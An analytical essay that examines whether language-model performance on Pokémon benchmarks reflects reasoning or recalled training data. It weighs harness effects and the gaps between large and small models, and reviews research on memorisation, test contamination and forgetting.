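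Success with a harness is also weak evidence of reasoning. A person has to think to find a way through a maze, but Anthonys' harness read the walkable tiles from the game's memory and computed the route with A*, a standard search algorithm. With the phases already laid out, the model's remaining work was largely following instructions and handling battles. It may have reasoned well about those, but the finishing time also depends on the algorithm and the instructions.

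A model can still recall facts about a game when the harness supplies none. Ashok and colleagues built a second harness with tools for mapping and navigation but no facts about particular games, and ran Gemini 3.6 Flash with it on Pokémon Red and Pokémon Brown, a little-documented fan-made game. In Red, the model's first subgoal was to trigger the scene with Professor Oak by leaving town, before anything on the screen had mentioned him. Within 100 rounds, it had obtained a Pokémon, beaten its rival, and travelled to the next town and back. In Brown, it never left the starting town. Brown's opening is a little harder because the professor lives in the next town, but the contrast suggests the model's early progress in Red owed a lot to recall.

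### Testing the model and the harness separately

The most direct way to isolate the model's contribution is to keep the harness fixed and swap the model. *Gemini 2.5* reports that swapping the model had a strong effect with the Blue harness. Karten and colleagues ran five models on their Emerald harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes to the first badge, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The difference must come from the models, but some of it reflects how quickly they produce text. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was the fastest even though it needed more actions than Gemini 3 Pro.

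Keeping a harness fixed across models is also hard. In *Research Notes*, o3 did not reliably read game information delivered as tool output, the format that worked for Claude, so the writer had to move it into a separate message. Identical code would have put o3 at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with how well it plays Pokémon.

These comparisons still don't yield a percentage of the score that belongs to the model. Suppose a strong model reaches 0 of Emerald's 15 milestones without a harness and 15 with one, while a weak model reaches 0 and 3. The harness is then worth 15 milestones to the strong model and 3 to the weak one. Switching from the weak model to the strong one is worth 12 milestones with the harness and nothing without it. In symbols, if *s*(*m*, *h*) is the score of model *m* with harness *h*, the interaction between the two is

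[*s*(strong, harness) − *s*(weak, harness)] − [*s*(strong, none) − *s*(weak, none)] = (15 − 3) − (0 − 0) = 12.

Those 12 milestones require both the strong model and the harness, so any rule for dividing the credit between them is arbitrary. A harness can therefore also create or hide a performance gap between larger and smaller models.

The model's contribution is getting harder to separate from the harness's as models start to build their own harnesses. Karten and colleagues designed Continual Harness to begin with no memories or hand-made tools. During the game, the model writes reusable skills, sets up helpers and revises its own prompt. On Red and Emerald, it completed early-to-middle milestones this way. A path-finder that a model writes for itself is the model's own work, unlike a supplied one, but the model may have remembered the method rather than invented it, since A* appears in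 many programming tutorials.

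## Does a gap between large and small models show reasoning?

Karten and colleagues treat a gap between two Google models as evidence that Pokémon battles test reasoning. The comparison is in an appendix to their paper on the PokéAgent benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, has a GXE (estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent) of 71% with direct prompting. Gemma3-1B, a freely downloadable model with about a billion parameters, has 29%. With the PokéChamp harness, which searches ahead through possible moves, Gemma's GXE rises to 53%.

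### The argument step by step

The organisers make their case in a few sentences. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Large models battle much better than small ones.
2. If the models had seen a lot of Pokémon material in training, the small ones would have relevant cached knowledge too.
3. With that knowledge, the small models would score closer to the large ones.
4. So the models have not seen much Pokémon material, and battling is out-of-distribution for them.
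5. So the gap comes from a difference in reasoning, which a harness can only partly make up for.

Step 4 is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where the organisers write that pretraining data contain extensive Pokémon knowledge. They presumably mean in step 4 only that models have had little practice at battling, even though they have read a lot about Pokémon. But then step 5 doesn't follow, because one model may have retained more of the facts than the other, and that could produce a gap without any difference in reasoning.

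Step 3 also doesn't estimate how much smaller the gap would be if the models relied on recall, so we can't tell whether 42 points is more than recall would produce. A test of pure recall would give a baseline. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports one using facts from Wikipedia. Gemma3-1B had failed to store 85% of them, while Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95%, a gap of about 80 points with hardly any reasoning involved. The comparison is a bit unfair to the organisers, because the type chart appears on far more web pages than a typical Wikipedia fact, and even a tiny model may have learned it. But competitive play also depends on thousands of rarer facts, such as which items a particular creature usually carries.

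### When would the gap be evidence?

A gap counts as evidence for reasoning only if it is more likely when the models differ in reasoning than when they differ in recall. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after seeing the gap = odds before × *P*(gap | reasoning) / *P*(gap | recall).

Suppose reasoning and recall start out as equally likely explanations. If a gap this large has an 80% chance of appearing under reasoning and a 10% chance under recall, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of reasoning, a probability of about 89%. If the chances are 80% and 60%, the odds are only 4 to 3, or about 57%. The organisers need something like the first case, but the Wikipedia result suggests that the second is closer to the truth, because a large gap is also likely under recall.

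A simple model shows why one gap can't separate the two. Let a model's score on a game be

score = *fK* + *R*,

where *K* is the number of points its stored knowledge would be worth in a completely familiar game, *f* is the game's familiarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and *R* is the number of points it earns by reasoning. Both *K* and *R* probably grow with size. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found gains in both from adding parameters. The gains in knowledge were larger and lasted longer, while most of the gain in reasoning came between roughly 1 and 8 billion parameters. That last detail helps the organisers a little, since Gemma3-1B sits at the bottom of that range and may well be short of reasoning ability.

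Writing Δ for the large model's value minus the small one's, the gap is

*f*Δ*K* + Δ*R* = 42.

This is one equation with two unknowns. Here are two invented ways of splitting the points, with *f* set to 1:

| | Small model | Large model | Gap from recall | Gap from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly recall | 20 + 9 = 29 | 60 + 11 = 71 | 40 | 2 |
| Mostly reasoning | 20 + 9 = 29 | 22 + 49 = 71 | 2 | 40 |

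In each sum, the first number is recall and the second is reasoning. Both rows have the same scores, 71 and 29, so we can't tell from the scores which row is right. More battles would measure the gap of 42 more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much of it comes from recall and how much from reasoning.

### Comparing two gaps

What would help is a second version of the game that is equally hard but less familiar. Call the familiarity of the two versions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>. If the tester measures the scale gap on both and subtracts, the reasoning terms cancel:

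(*f*<sub>1</sub>Δ*K* + Δ*R*) − (*f*<sub>2</sub>Δ*K* + Δ*R*) = (*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>)Δ*K*.

Suppose the new version has a familiarity of 0.25. In the mostly-recall case, the small model scores 5 + 9 = 14 and the large one 15 + 11 = 26, so the gap shrinks from 42 points to 12. In the mostly-reasoning case, the small model also scores 14, but the large one scores 5.5 + 49 = 54.5, so the gap is still 40.5 points. Both models lose points in both cases, so the tester can learn little about the source of the gap from a fall in scores and has to check whether the large model keeps its lead.

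Nobody knows *f*<sub>2</sub> exactly, and it is unlikely to be zero, because almost any game resembles something in the training data. As long as *f*<sub>2</sub> isn't negative, the subtraction gives a minimum for recall's share. In the mostly-recall case, the subtraction gives 30 points, but the true figure is 40. Pleiss and colleagues made a related comparison in chess of how much newer models gained on familiar and unfamiliar positions.

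The method relies on assumptions that are hard to satisfy in Pokémon, including that the two versions are equally hard. If the new version has only three types, there is less to work out, so reasoning gives the large model a smaller lead, and the subtraction wrongly counts the reduction as recall. A tester could match the difficulty by shuffling the names of the types, so that Fire behaves as Water used to, and giving every model the new chart. Somebody who had never heard of Pokémon would find the two games equally hard. But a model that remembers the old chart may keep applying it, and the model that remembers it best may be hurt most by this. The subtraction would then overstate how much of the gap comes from recall. Invented type names would probably avoid this problem.

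If the small model already loses nearly every battle, its score can't fall much further on the unfamiliar version, while the large model's can, so the gap may shrink whatever caused it. GXE makes a drop in performance harder to notice because it only compares a model with the others in the pool. If a new type chart made all of them worse to the same degree, their GXEs would barely change. A fixed opponent would be better, such as a simple program that looks up the new chart in a table and plays as well as it did before.

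The most doubtful assumption is that knowledge and reasoning make additive contributions to the score. In a battle their contributions often multiply, because a model can't work out the better move without both knowing the damage multipliers and being able to compare moves. Suppose the score is 100 × *k* × *r*, where *k* is the share of the relevant facts that a model knows and *r* is how well it uses them. Let both models know 80% of the facts in the familiar game and 40% in the unfamiliar one, with *r* at 0.9 for the large model and 0.4 for the small one. The large and small models then score 72 and 32 in the familiar game, and 36 and 16 in the unfamiliar one. The gap halves from 40 points to 20, even though the two models know the same facts and differ only in reasoning. Comparing ratios would give the right answer here, since the large model scores 2.25 times as much as the small one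 in both games. But a tester would first need a reason to think that knowledge and reasoning multiply in this way.

Another approach is to put the facts the small model may lack in its prompt. If the gap then closes, missing facts caused it. Zhuo and colleagues gave facts and exact damage figures to a single model. Repeating the experiment with a large and a small model would be more informative, preferably with the facts and the damage figures tested separately. However, a model may not use the facts it is given. In the PokéChamp paper, Karten and colleagues suggest that what a model learned in training can outweigh up-to-date statistics in its prompt. A large and a small model given the same facts could therefore still rely partly on different information from training.

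### What the battle scores show about size

The benchmark's main results chart gives different figures from the appendix. In the chart, Gemini 3 Flash has a GXE of 82% and Gemma3-1B has 13%, or 42% with the PokéChamp harness. The gap is therefore 69 points, and the harness closes 29 of them. GXE depends on which players are in the pool, so the chart and appendix figures may come from different dates. The organisers state that all their language-model players use a harness, so "direct prompting" presumably means a simpler harness that still converts the battle into text.

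Whichever figures are right, the two models differ in much more than size. Gemini 3 Flash is newer and was trained differently, and Google has not published its parameter count. It also belongs to a family of models that think before answering by default, as Calderon and colleagues note, whereas Gemma 3 models do so only if instructed to in the prompt. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

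Comparing models from the same family removes some of them. The table uses the GXE figures from the chart. The size order of the Gemini, Grok and Claude models is inferred from their names and prices.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Larger minus smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 13% | 4B: 25% | +12 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 25% | 12B: 37% | +12 |
| Qwen3 | 4B: 37% | 8B: 29% | −8 |
| Qwen3 | 8B: 29% | 14B: 43% | +14 |
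| Gemini 2.5 | Flash Lite: 37% | Flash: 56% | +19 |
| Claude 4.6 | Sonnet: 55% | Opus: 70% | +15 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash: 82% | Pro: 76% | −6 |
| Grok-3 | Mini: 60% | Standard: 54% | −6 |

Gemma 3 gives the clearest evidence that size matters, because performance rises steadily over its three sizes. But this rise doesn't favour reasoning over recall as the explanation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tested models on 24 benchmarks and found that larger Gemma 3 models had a substantial advantage in knowledge and only a modest one in reasoning. They also warn that models within a family can differ in their training data, architecture and later tuning, so even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

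The harness results for Gemma 3 are more encouraging for the organisers. With the PokéChamp harness, the 1B model scores 42% and the 4B model 47%, which reduces the 4B model's lead from 12 points to 5. The harness does much of the looking ahead, and if that is why the gap narrows, the 4B model's advantage came partly from working out consequences. But the harness also supplies statistics about what opponents are likely to be carrying, which could make up for missing knowledge. The gap that remains with a harness is ambiguous too, because it reflects whatever the harness doesn't provide, which may include a memory of how popular teams usually play.

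In the Gemini 3 and Grok-3 pairs, the smaller model scores higher than the larger one. Neither result is solid. Total cost divided by cost per battle gives about 45 battles for Gemini 3 Flash and 41 for Gemini 3 Pro. If GXE behaves roughly like a plain win rate, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18/45 + 0.76 × 0.24/41) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 points, which is more than the 6 points between them. Grok-3 Mini played about 147 battles and Grok-3 about 186, for a standard error of about 5 points. So the larger models may not really be worse. But a rough 95% range for Grok-3's lead over Grok-3 Mini runs from −17 to +5 points, which makes a large advantage for the bigger model unlikely. That is awkward for anyone who treats size as a stand-in for reasoning ability, and equally awkward for anyone who thinks the scores mostly reflect how much a model has stored.

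### Is thinking time better evidence than size?

Grok-3 and Grok-3 Mini make a more informative pair than Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma3-1B. In the Google pair, the winner probably has more stored knowledge and reasons better, so either could explain the result. In the Grok pair, the larger model, Grok-3, probably has more stored knowledge, but Grok-3 Mini wrote an average of 1,262 tokens per turn, against Grok-3's nine. If battles depended mainly on recall, Grok-3 should have won. It finished slightly behind, and Grok-3 Mini's written reasoning is a plausible explanation.

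Thinking also helps models remember. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that letting a model reason improves its answers to simple factual questions that don't require any reasoning. They concluded that the extra tokens give the model room for more computation, whatever the tokens contain. They also found that writing down related facts makes the wanted one easier to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for it had stored but couldn't produce directly. Grok-3 Mini may therefore have used some of its 1,262 tokens to recall the type chart or an opponent's usual moves.

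The two Grok models also had different training, so a cleaner experiment would compare a single model with thinking on and off, which keeps its stored knowledge fixed. The tester could run both settings with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. If thinking helps just as much when the prompt includes the facts, it is probably doing more than retrieving them.

Across the 14 models in the organisers' cost records, output tokens per turn correlate only weakly with GXE, with a rank correlation of about 0.15. MiniMax M2.5 wrote the most, at 6,218 tokens per turn, and came tenth. Kimi K2.5 wrote 4,510 and came thirteenth. Both played fewer than 20 battles, so their places are uncertain. Long outputs can also reflect poor reasoning. The organisers describe Qwen models getting stuck in loops of damage calculations and rechecking matchups as basic as Water against Fire. *PokéAI* (2025), which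 describes a system for playing Pokémon Red, reports that reasoning models had no significant edge in battles in preliminary tests and may have made worse decisions by overthinking. However, the battles were simple and the tests were not a full evaluation.

The token counts may be wrong for the Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro rank first, third and fifth with between 54 and 115 tokens per turn, which is oddly few for models that think by default. Willison (2025) describes a similar undercount in *llm-gemini 0.19.1*. Google's interface reported the tokens in a Gemini thinking model's visible answer and hidden thoughts separately, and Willison's software recorded too few because it didn't add the two numbers together. Another developer had fixed a similar error in a coding benchmark. If the organisers' software counted only the visible answer, the Gemini figures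 leave out most of the reasoning. The listed costs can't show whether this happened if the organisers calculated them from the same counts.

Leaving out the three Gemini models raises the correlation to about 0.37, which is still weak for 11 models. The Grok pair's counts are less likely to omit reasoning. Grok-3 Mini's count is so high that it almost certainly includes its reasoning, and because both models come from xAI, Grok-3's count is probably complete too.

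### The organisers' best defence

The organisers could use their own specialised programs to defend the second step of their argument. Kakuna, a neural network with 142 million parameters, trained on recorded and computer-generated battles and has a GXE of 71% against human players under the latest rules. Gemma3-1B has about seven times as many parameters and is among the weakest players in a pool of language models. The two faced different opponents, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a network doesn't need a billion parameters to battle well. Gemma seems to lack training on battles. If ordinary language-model training included anything like Kakuna's training data, even a small model should have picked up some skill.

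This is a good argument that competitive play was rare in Gemma's training data, or at least that Gemma learned little from it. The comparison is limited because Kakuna can devote its whole network to one game, while Gemma has to store several languages and much else in its billion parameters. Still, the comparison is better support than the scale gap for the organisers' claim that battling is out-of-distribution.

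However, this argument doesn't show that Gemini 3 Flash reasons, because it depends only on Gemma's poor play. Google may have given Gemini training that Gemma never received, such as training on battle logs or reinforcement learning through play. Even if it didn't, Gemini may have memorized more of what people have written about the game. Kakuna shows how well a network can learn to play through practice, even when it chooses each move without searching ahead or writing out any reasoning.

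## Do larger models also remember more?

The argument from the gap between large and small models assumes that both hold much the same cached knowledge. Researchers have measured how much models of different sizes remember and found that this depends heavily on how often the material occurred in training.

### Word-for-word memorisation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Because the training data was public, the researchers could give a model the start of a passage from it and check whether the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages that a model completed.

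Most of GPT-Neo's success came from memory rather than from skill at guessing predictable text, which might also improve with model size. GPT-2, a similar family trained on different data, completed about 6% of the same passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Larger GPT-2 models did hardly better than smaller ones.

Models also completed more passages when the text had appeared more often in training and when the prompt was longer. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450. A short question can therefore fail to reveal text that a model has stored.

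The 19-point figure comes from a sample that Carlini and colleagues filled with repeated passages. With randomly chosen passages of 1,000 tokens, the largest model completed the ending 7% of the time and the smallest 4%. So size made only a small difference for ordinary text, most of which occurs rarely. Some passages, such as open-source software licences, were so common that all four models had memorised them.

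Training data can matter more than model size. The OPT models were trained on a modified version of the same data, with duplicates removed. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller share of the passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model.

### Planting a test in the training data

Being able to recite a text does not necessarily raise a model's test score. Several groups have measured how scores change when test questions and answers are added to the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on data that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The models scored close to zero with up to about ten copies, and their scores rose sharply at around 100. Larger models gained more from the same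 number of copies.

The advantage of size is greater than it looks, because the largest model gained more from copies of the test set than the smallest did, even though they made up a much smaller share of its training data. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, about 0.7 billion tokens for the smallest and 6.9 billion for the largest. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so a hundred copies make up about a fifth of the smallest model's training data but only 2% of the largest model's.

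The gains vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers. The models had memorized particular solutions rather than learned to solve the problems. But models that had seen no copies of the problems also scored about zero, so the experiment could easily have missed a slight improvement in mathematics. It also can't show what happens in a model that can both remember and reason, as the researchers acknowledge.

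Longer solutions were harder to recite. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, it would get through 100 tokens with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37 and 400 tokens with probability 0.99<sup>400</sup> ≈ 0.02. Real models do better than this because the part they have already recited makes the next token easier to predict. Let *L*<sub>*t*</sub> be the model's loss at token *t*, which is low when the model gives the correct token a high probability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for most of their models

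*L*<sub>*t*</sub> ≈ *E* + *At*<sup>−*α*</sup>,

where *E* is the part of the loss that remains however much of the solution the model has recited. If *E* is above zero, the chance of finishing still shrinks exponentially with length. With enough copies in the training data, *E* falls to almost zero and *α* rises above 1, and the model can recite very long solutions.

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, which makes reciting harder. The researchers compared this with always taking the most likely token, using the largest model and 316 copies. Random choice cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on 400-token solutions.

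*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on translation, with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both models trained on the same 325 billion tokens, so the planted sentences made up the same share of each model's data. Planting test sentences together with their translations raised the small model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, by up to about 9 points and the large model's by up to 30. On average, the large model gained 2.5 times as much as the small one.

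Planting only the original sentences, or only the translations, had smaller and less consistent effects. If games work the same way, a model may gain more from battle logs, which pair a situation with a move, than from a page that describes the creatures. Planting also did not help with Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese, which the researchers had left out of the rest of the training data. Even after 100 copies, the larger model scored below 2. A model apparently needs some grasp of a language before copied sentences help it. The same may be true of the shorthand that competitive Pokémon players use, in which case a small model could train on a lot of their advice and learn little from it.

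### When models forget

A model can also forget what it has memorised. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) planted multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks in the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. After training on 40 tokens per parameter, a 124-million-parameter model scored 18 points higher on questions it had seen 12 times than on unseen ones. There was no detectable difference after 300 tokens per parameter, which is 15 times the amount that an earlier study of a model called Chinchilla had found to make good use of computing power.

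Forgetting is partly due to weight decay, a routine step in training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. If *γ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the learning rate at step *i* and *λ* is the strength of the decay, the fraction of a change made at step *t*<sub>1</sub> that survives until step *t*<sub>2</sub> is

(1 − *γ*<sub>*t*<sub>1</sub>+1</sub>*λ*) × … × (1 − *γ*<sub>*t*<sub>2</sub></sub>*λ*).

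If *γλ* stays at 0.00003, for example, about 5% of the change is left after 100,000 steps. The models forgot faster than this formula predicts, so weight decay can't fully explain the forgetting. Fresh text seems to matter too, because a model that Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens never completely forgot the planted questions.

Larger models forget as well. The researchers took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four benchmarks, four times each. Its accuracy on them rose by 17 percentage points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, it had lost 87% of that gain. A 1-billion-parameter version forgot faster.

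Contamination has a large effect in some studies and none in others. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, explain this by capacity, meaning the number of parameters, and what they call incentive, meaning how much memorising the test would reduce the model's training loss. On this account, the incentive depends on the dose, which is the test's share of all the training tokens. Ten copies of a million-token test make up 1% of a billion-token training run but only 0.001% of a trillion-token run, where memorising them would barely reduce the loss. Training for longer on fresh text lowers the dose, and so lowers the benefit that even a large model gets from the copies.

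*Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) reports that extra training data did not dilute contamination in Pythia models, another open family. However, it measured the probability a model assigns to a leaked sentence. That probability can stay slightly raised without changing any of the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, so the two findings may be compatible.

Models probably forget Pokémon facts less easily than a planted test, because pages about the games probably appear throughout training. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly over the whole run, and Kocyigit and colleagues found the same for translations. A model that has learned the type chart has probably kept it, but may well have lost the details of a tournament report that appeared only once, early in training.

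### Common facts and rare facts

Most of what a model knows about a game is likely to be facts that it has met in many different wordings, so studies of factual recall are closer to the Pokémon case than studies of copied text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked automatically whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best-fitting curve was

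quality = *σ*(1.48 log<sub>10</sub>*P* + 0.46 log<sub>10</sub>*S* − 5.19).

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic occurs in training data. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle.

The formula shows how the scale gap depends on exposure. With quality on a scale of 0 to 100, it gives these predictions for a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 100 billion:

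| Works on the topic | 1 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 21 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 40 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 63 | 55 |

For this pair of models, the gap widens with more exposure, whereas the organisers' argument depends on it narrowing. The gap must narrow eventually because the larger model's score can't go above 100, but the formula predicts that this would start at about 100 million works, far more than any topic in the study had. The narrowing starts sooner for two larger models, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The predicted gap between them is 20 points for a topic with 32 works, 27 points at about 13,000 works and 23 points at 1.2 million.

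The formula explains only about 60% of the variation in quality, and the study is correlational, but the formula is consistent with the references the models gave. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave nine references for political science, eight of which were the same famous book with different dates. Larger models correctly cited more obscure papers. The median paper cited correctly had 2,419 citations for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

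Scholarly references are unusually hard to remember because the author, title, year and journal all have to be right. Small models do much better on simple, common facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) measured recall of six kinds of fact and found that overall accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. On capital cities and official languages, however, models with 1.4 billion parameters or more scored at least 85%. A small model can evidently know the same facts as a large one if they are common enough.

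### Where small models keep up

A test of arithmetic also gives the organisers' premise some support. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new word problems written by people to closely match GSM8k, an older public test. A model that had partly memorised GSM8k should do worse on GSM1k. If small models rely on memorisation more than large ones, the larger model's lead should be wider on GSM1k. The table gives that lead, in percentage points, for five pairs of models.

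| Pair | Lead on the old test | Lead on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B and 70B | 16.2 | 21.0 |
| Yi Chat, 6B and 34B | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Xwin-Math, 7B and 70B | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| Gemma, 2B and 7B | 33.4 | 30.6 |
| CodeLlama, 7B and 70B | 35.2 | 32.1 |

In the first three pairs, the gap between the small and large models was narrower on the familiar test than on the new problems, as the premise predicts. The smaller Llama dropped 6.2 points on the new problems and the larger one only 1.4. The larger model may have memorised just as much of the old test, but it also solved about 90% of the new problems, so memorisation could add little to its score. Zhang and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of memorisation, and they think it unlikely that the company had kept the test out of only that model's data. In the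 other two pairs, the gap was wider on the familiar test, though by margins small enough to be chance.

Even where the premise holds, the effect is modest. The larger Llama still led by 16 points on a test that had been public for years and had thousands of similar practice problems, so a large gap is not a sign that a test is unfamiliar.

Small networks can also learn to play Pokémon. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* presents Metamon, a platform for training networks on battle logs. The researchers trained networks of 15 million, 50 million and 200 million parameters on about 475,000 human battles. They later added battles between their own programs, bringing the data to as many as 5 million recordings, each showing a battle from one player's side. The best network had 200 million parameters, a fifth as many as Gemma3-1B. It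 reached a GXE of 64% to 80% against people in the four oldest generations of the games, which put it in roughly the top tenth of active players.

Practice seems to have mattered more than size. A network as big as the best version but trained only on the human battles reached only 41–58%, although the researchers had also changed the training method slightly by the time of the best version. Size clearly helped networks that only imitated human players, but the benefit was less clear for those that used reinforcement learning. The networks also played worse in divisions with fewer recorded battles.

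### How exposure changes the gap

These findings are compatible if exposure can have opposite effects, and Bordt and colleagues found both effects in a single experiment. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of their smallest and largest models on questions grouped by how many times they appeared in training.

| Copies in the training data | 124 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters | Gap |
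|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2 | 52.1 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 48.1 | 67.6 | 19.5 |
| 12 | 56.9 | 82.3 | 25.4 |
| 32 | 80.7 | 91.9 | 11.2 |
| 144 | 96.5 | 95.4 | −1.1 |

With no copies, the larger model leads by 10 points, presumably because it has greater general knowledge and ability. A few copies raise its score much more than the smaller model's. By 144 copies, the smaller model has learned the answers too and has caught up. The larger model also trained on about 13 times as much text, so each copy made up a smaller share of its training data. If the shares had been equal, its lead after four or 12 copies might have been even wider.

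The same pattern would reconcile the other studies, but this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested on a game. If the material was in neither model's training data, neither can recall it, so recall adds nothing to the gap between them. With moderate exposure, the large model retains much more than the small one, and the gap is wide. With very heavy exposure, as with capital cities, even the small model has learned the material, and the gap narrows again. The amount of exposure at which it starts to narrow depends on the sizes of the models and the complexity of the material.

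This is a problem for measuring the scale gap on a familiar game and again on a less familiar version. The simple formula behind that method is based on the assumption that recall's part of the gap shrinks steadily as familiarity falls. But suppose the original game is like the row with 144 copies and the altered version is like the row with 12. The gap would grow from −1 to 25 points, and a tester might credit the increase to reasoning when most of it came from recall. The method is safest when the altered version is so unfamiliar that neither model can recall much.

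Prose about Pokémon probably ranges from common facts, such as the type chart, to rare ones, such as which opponents a less popular creature can outspeed. Battles often depend on the rare facts, so for competitive play the prose most resembles the case of moderate exposure, where recall produces the widest gaps between models. The 42-point GXE gap that Karten and colleagues cite is therefore poor evidence that the models had little relevant material to recall.

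Gemma3-1B's weak play is evidence against heavy exposure to battle logs, but not against moderate exposure. Gemini could have learned a lot from a moderate number of logs while Gemma learned very little.

### Why copied tests are a poor guide to games

Word-for-word memory helps a model much less in a battle than on a leaked test. A model can recite a memorised solution to a test question from start to finish, but in a battle the opponent may do something on the second turn that no memorised sequence covers.

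Remembering facts probably helps more than the copying experiments suggest. The models that failed on reworded mathematics problems had seen each problem in only one wording. A fact about Charizard appears in guides, forum arguments and tournament reports, and a model trained on it in so many forms can probably use it in a new situation. Spiesberger and colleagues found shallow generalisation in Olmo 3, which also supports this.

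None of these studies measures how many GXE points a remembered fact adds. To find out, researchers could train language models of several sizes on measured amounts of Pokémon text and have them battle a fixed opponent. The models would have to be large enough to play sensibly without that text. Otherwise the experiment would have the same weakness as the one on MATH, where the models could not solve problems when recall failed.

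## Can contamination be ruled out when the training data are secret?

Researchers who plant test items in a model's training data know how many copies went in. Outsiders studying a commercial model have to infer this from the model itself, and most methods for doing so assume a written test with fixed questions and answers. A positive result from one of these methods can be good evidence of contamination, but a negative result is much weaker evidence of its absence, especially for a game.

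### Searching for copied text

Developers can search their own training data, and most look for long runs of text that also occur in a test. This misses soft contamination, because the wording differs. Spiesberger and colleagues give an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data includes another function that does the same job with a different method and variable names. A model that learns from it has learned what the exercise tests, but no long run of text matches.

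To find such equivalents, the researchers used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared test items with all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, and had a language model judge the closest matches. Every MBPP exercise had at least one equivalent, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The researchers then checked how many of these equivalents the developers' published filters would have removed.

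| Filter | CodeForces equivalents removed | MBPP equivalents removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: 13 words in a row | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4: 50 characters in a row | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tried, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The MBPP figure is reliable, because about 40% of the close matches were real equivalents. The 76% for CodeForces is less reliable. A problem counts if the judge accepts even one of its 100 closest matches as an equivalent, so a low error rate can flag many problems. If the judge wrongly accepted 1.4% of matches, it would flag 1 − 0.986<sup>100</sup> ≈ 76% of problems even if none had an equivalent. In a check against human labels, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-equivalents, though a second model rechecked the matches it flagged. However, errors of that size can't explain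 why 28% of CodeForces problems had an equivalent as their single closest match. The search covered very little of the pretraining data, so it must have missed some equivalents.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether a realistic amount of this material raises scores. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalents of any given test item. They then trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, replacing 500 of them with reworded versions of half the problems in the reasoning benchmark MuSR. On the other half, which they had not seen in any form, the models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than versions trained without the replacements.

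That rate may be too high for most tests. MBPP's exercises are so basic that many programmers have written their own versions, whereas the search found no equivalents of MuSR. The benefit also varied between benchmarks. Reworded puzzles barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one way of rewording them lowered scores. Reworded MBPP exercises also raised scores on a different coding benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so in that case the models seem to have learned something broader than how to pass one test.

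### Looking for signs in the model

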